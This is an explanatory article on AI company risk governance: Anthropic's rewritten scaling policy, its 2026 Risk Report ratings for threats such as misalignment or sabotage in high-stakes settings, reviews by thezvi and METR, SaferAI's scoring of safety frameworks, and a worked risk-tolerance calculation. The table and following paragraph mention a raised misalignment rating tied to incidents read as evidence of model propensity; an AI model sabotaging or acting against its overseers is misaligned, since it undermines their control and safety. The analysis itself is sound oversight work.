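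Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the details. The old commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. Using that clause would have tempted the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. Williams and Freund would rather have a company admit its constraints than leave in place a promise it won't follow. They also value the coverage of internal models and note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards.

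Their defence is persuasive about honesty but less so about incentives. A company that rates its own risk "high" will face awkward questions from customers, staff and regulators, so it still has a reason to choose "low". The old policy at least defined its thresholds in a few sentences. thezvi points out that the ratings have no strict definitions, so the choice between "very low", "low" and "medium" depends partly on the rater's mood.

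### What the first two reports concluded

The first report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors. By the second report, the company was also doing much of its internal work with Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it called Model 2.

| Threat model | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings (earlier "sabotage") | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
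| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible (later revised to low) | Low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the misalignment rating because of the recent cybersecurity incidents. The incidents were evidence about propensity and the company's own controls. For automated research, the problem was that the most concrete capability tests no longer registered improvements. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

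In both February and August, Anthropic concluded that continuing to develop and deploy its models passes a cost-benefit test. It counts among the benefits its safety research, its support for some regulation and the example it sets for other companies. thezvi sees some merit in this but observes that Anthropic cannot be objective about whether it should continue. February's "overall" assessment also amounted only to a statement that the risk from each of four priority threats was low, with a caveat about the company's effect on the speed of AI progress. Four low risks can add up to a larger one. If "low" meant a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, and the four were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be almost 4%.

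METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, with access to some unpublished material, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. METR had several objections to the rigour of the argument, including how Anthropic interpreted its evidence on how people used the model. The review shows why readers of a Risk Report need to check the reasoning as well as the rating, though it does not mean that the risk was high. Anthropic's policy of publishing the reasoning makes this check possible.

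### How much risk is acceptable

To decide whether to release a model, a company needs a risk tolerance as well as a good estimate of risk. A risk tolerance states the most risk the company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks and found that risk tolerances were largely missing. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

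Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and set capability thresholds that nobody could trace back to a tolerable level of harm. Most also scored near zero on looking for unknown risks outside their chosen categories.

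The percentages deserve some caution because Stelling and colleagues measured what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. Their criteria came from industries with decades of experience and accident records, and they scored Anthropic's policy before its 2026 rewrite. The finding about risk tolerance is less sensitive to these choices, since a reader can check whether a framework contains a probability. Companies may also have a legal reason to stay vague, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a promise to keep risk "acceptable" is hard to break.

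Righetti's estimates can be used to convert a limit on expected deaths into a capability threshold. Suppose a company decided that its models must not add more than 1,000 expected deaths a year from lone attackers. Righetti estimates that a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science graduates who can make a virus, combined with help in planning, would add about 12,000. If the harm is roughly proportional to the rise, the company's threshold would have to be about 0.8 points. A trial would need roughly 12,000 people in each group to detect an increase that small from a starting rate of 5%, whereas the 2025 trial had 153 in all. The company could not realistically show by testing novices that its model was below the threshold, so it would have to show that its safeguards prevent about 92% of the added harm.
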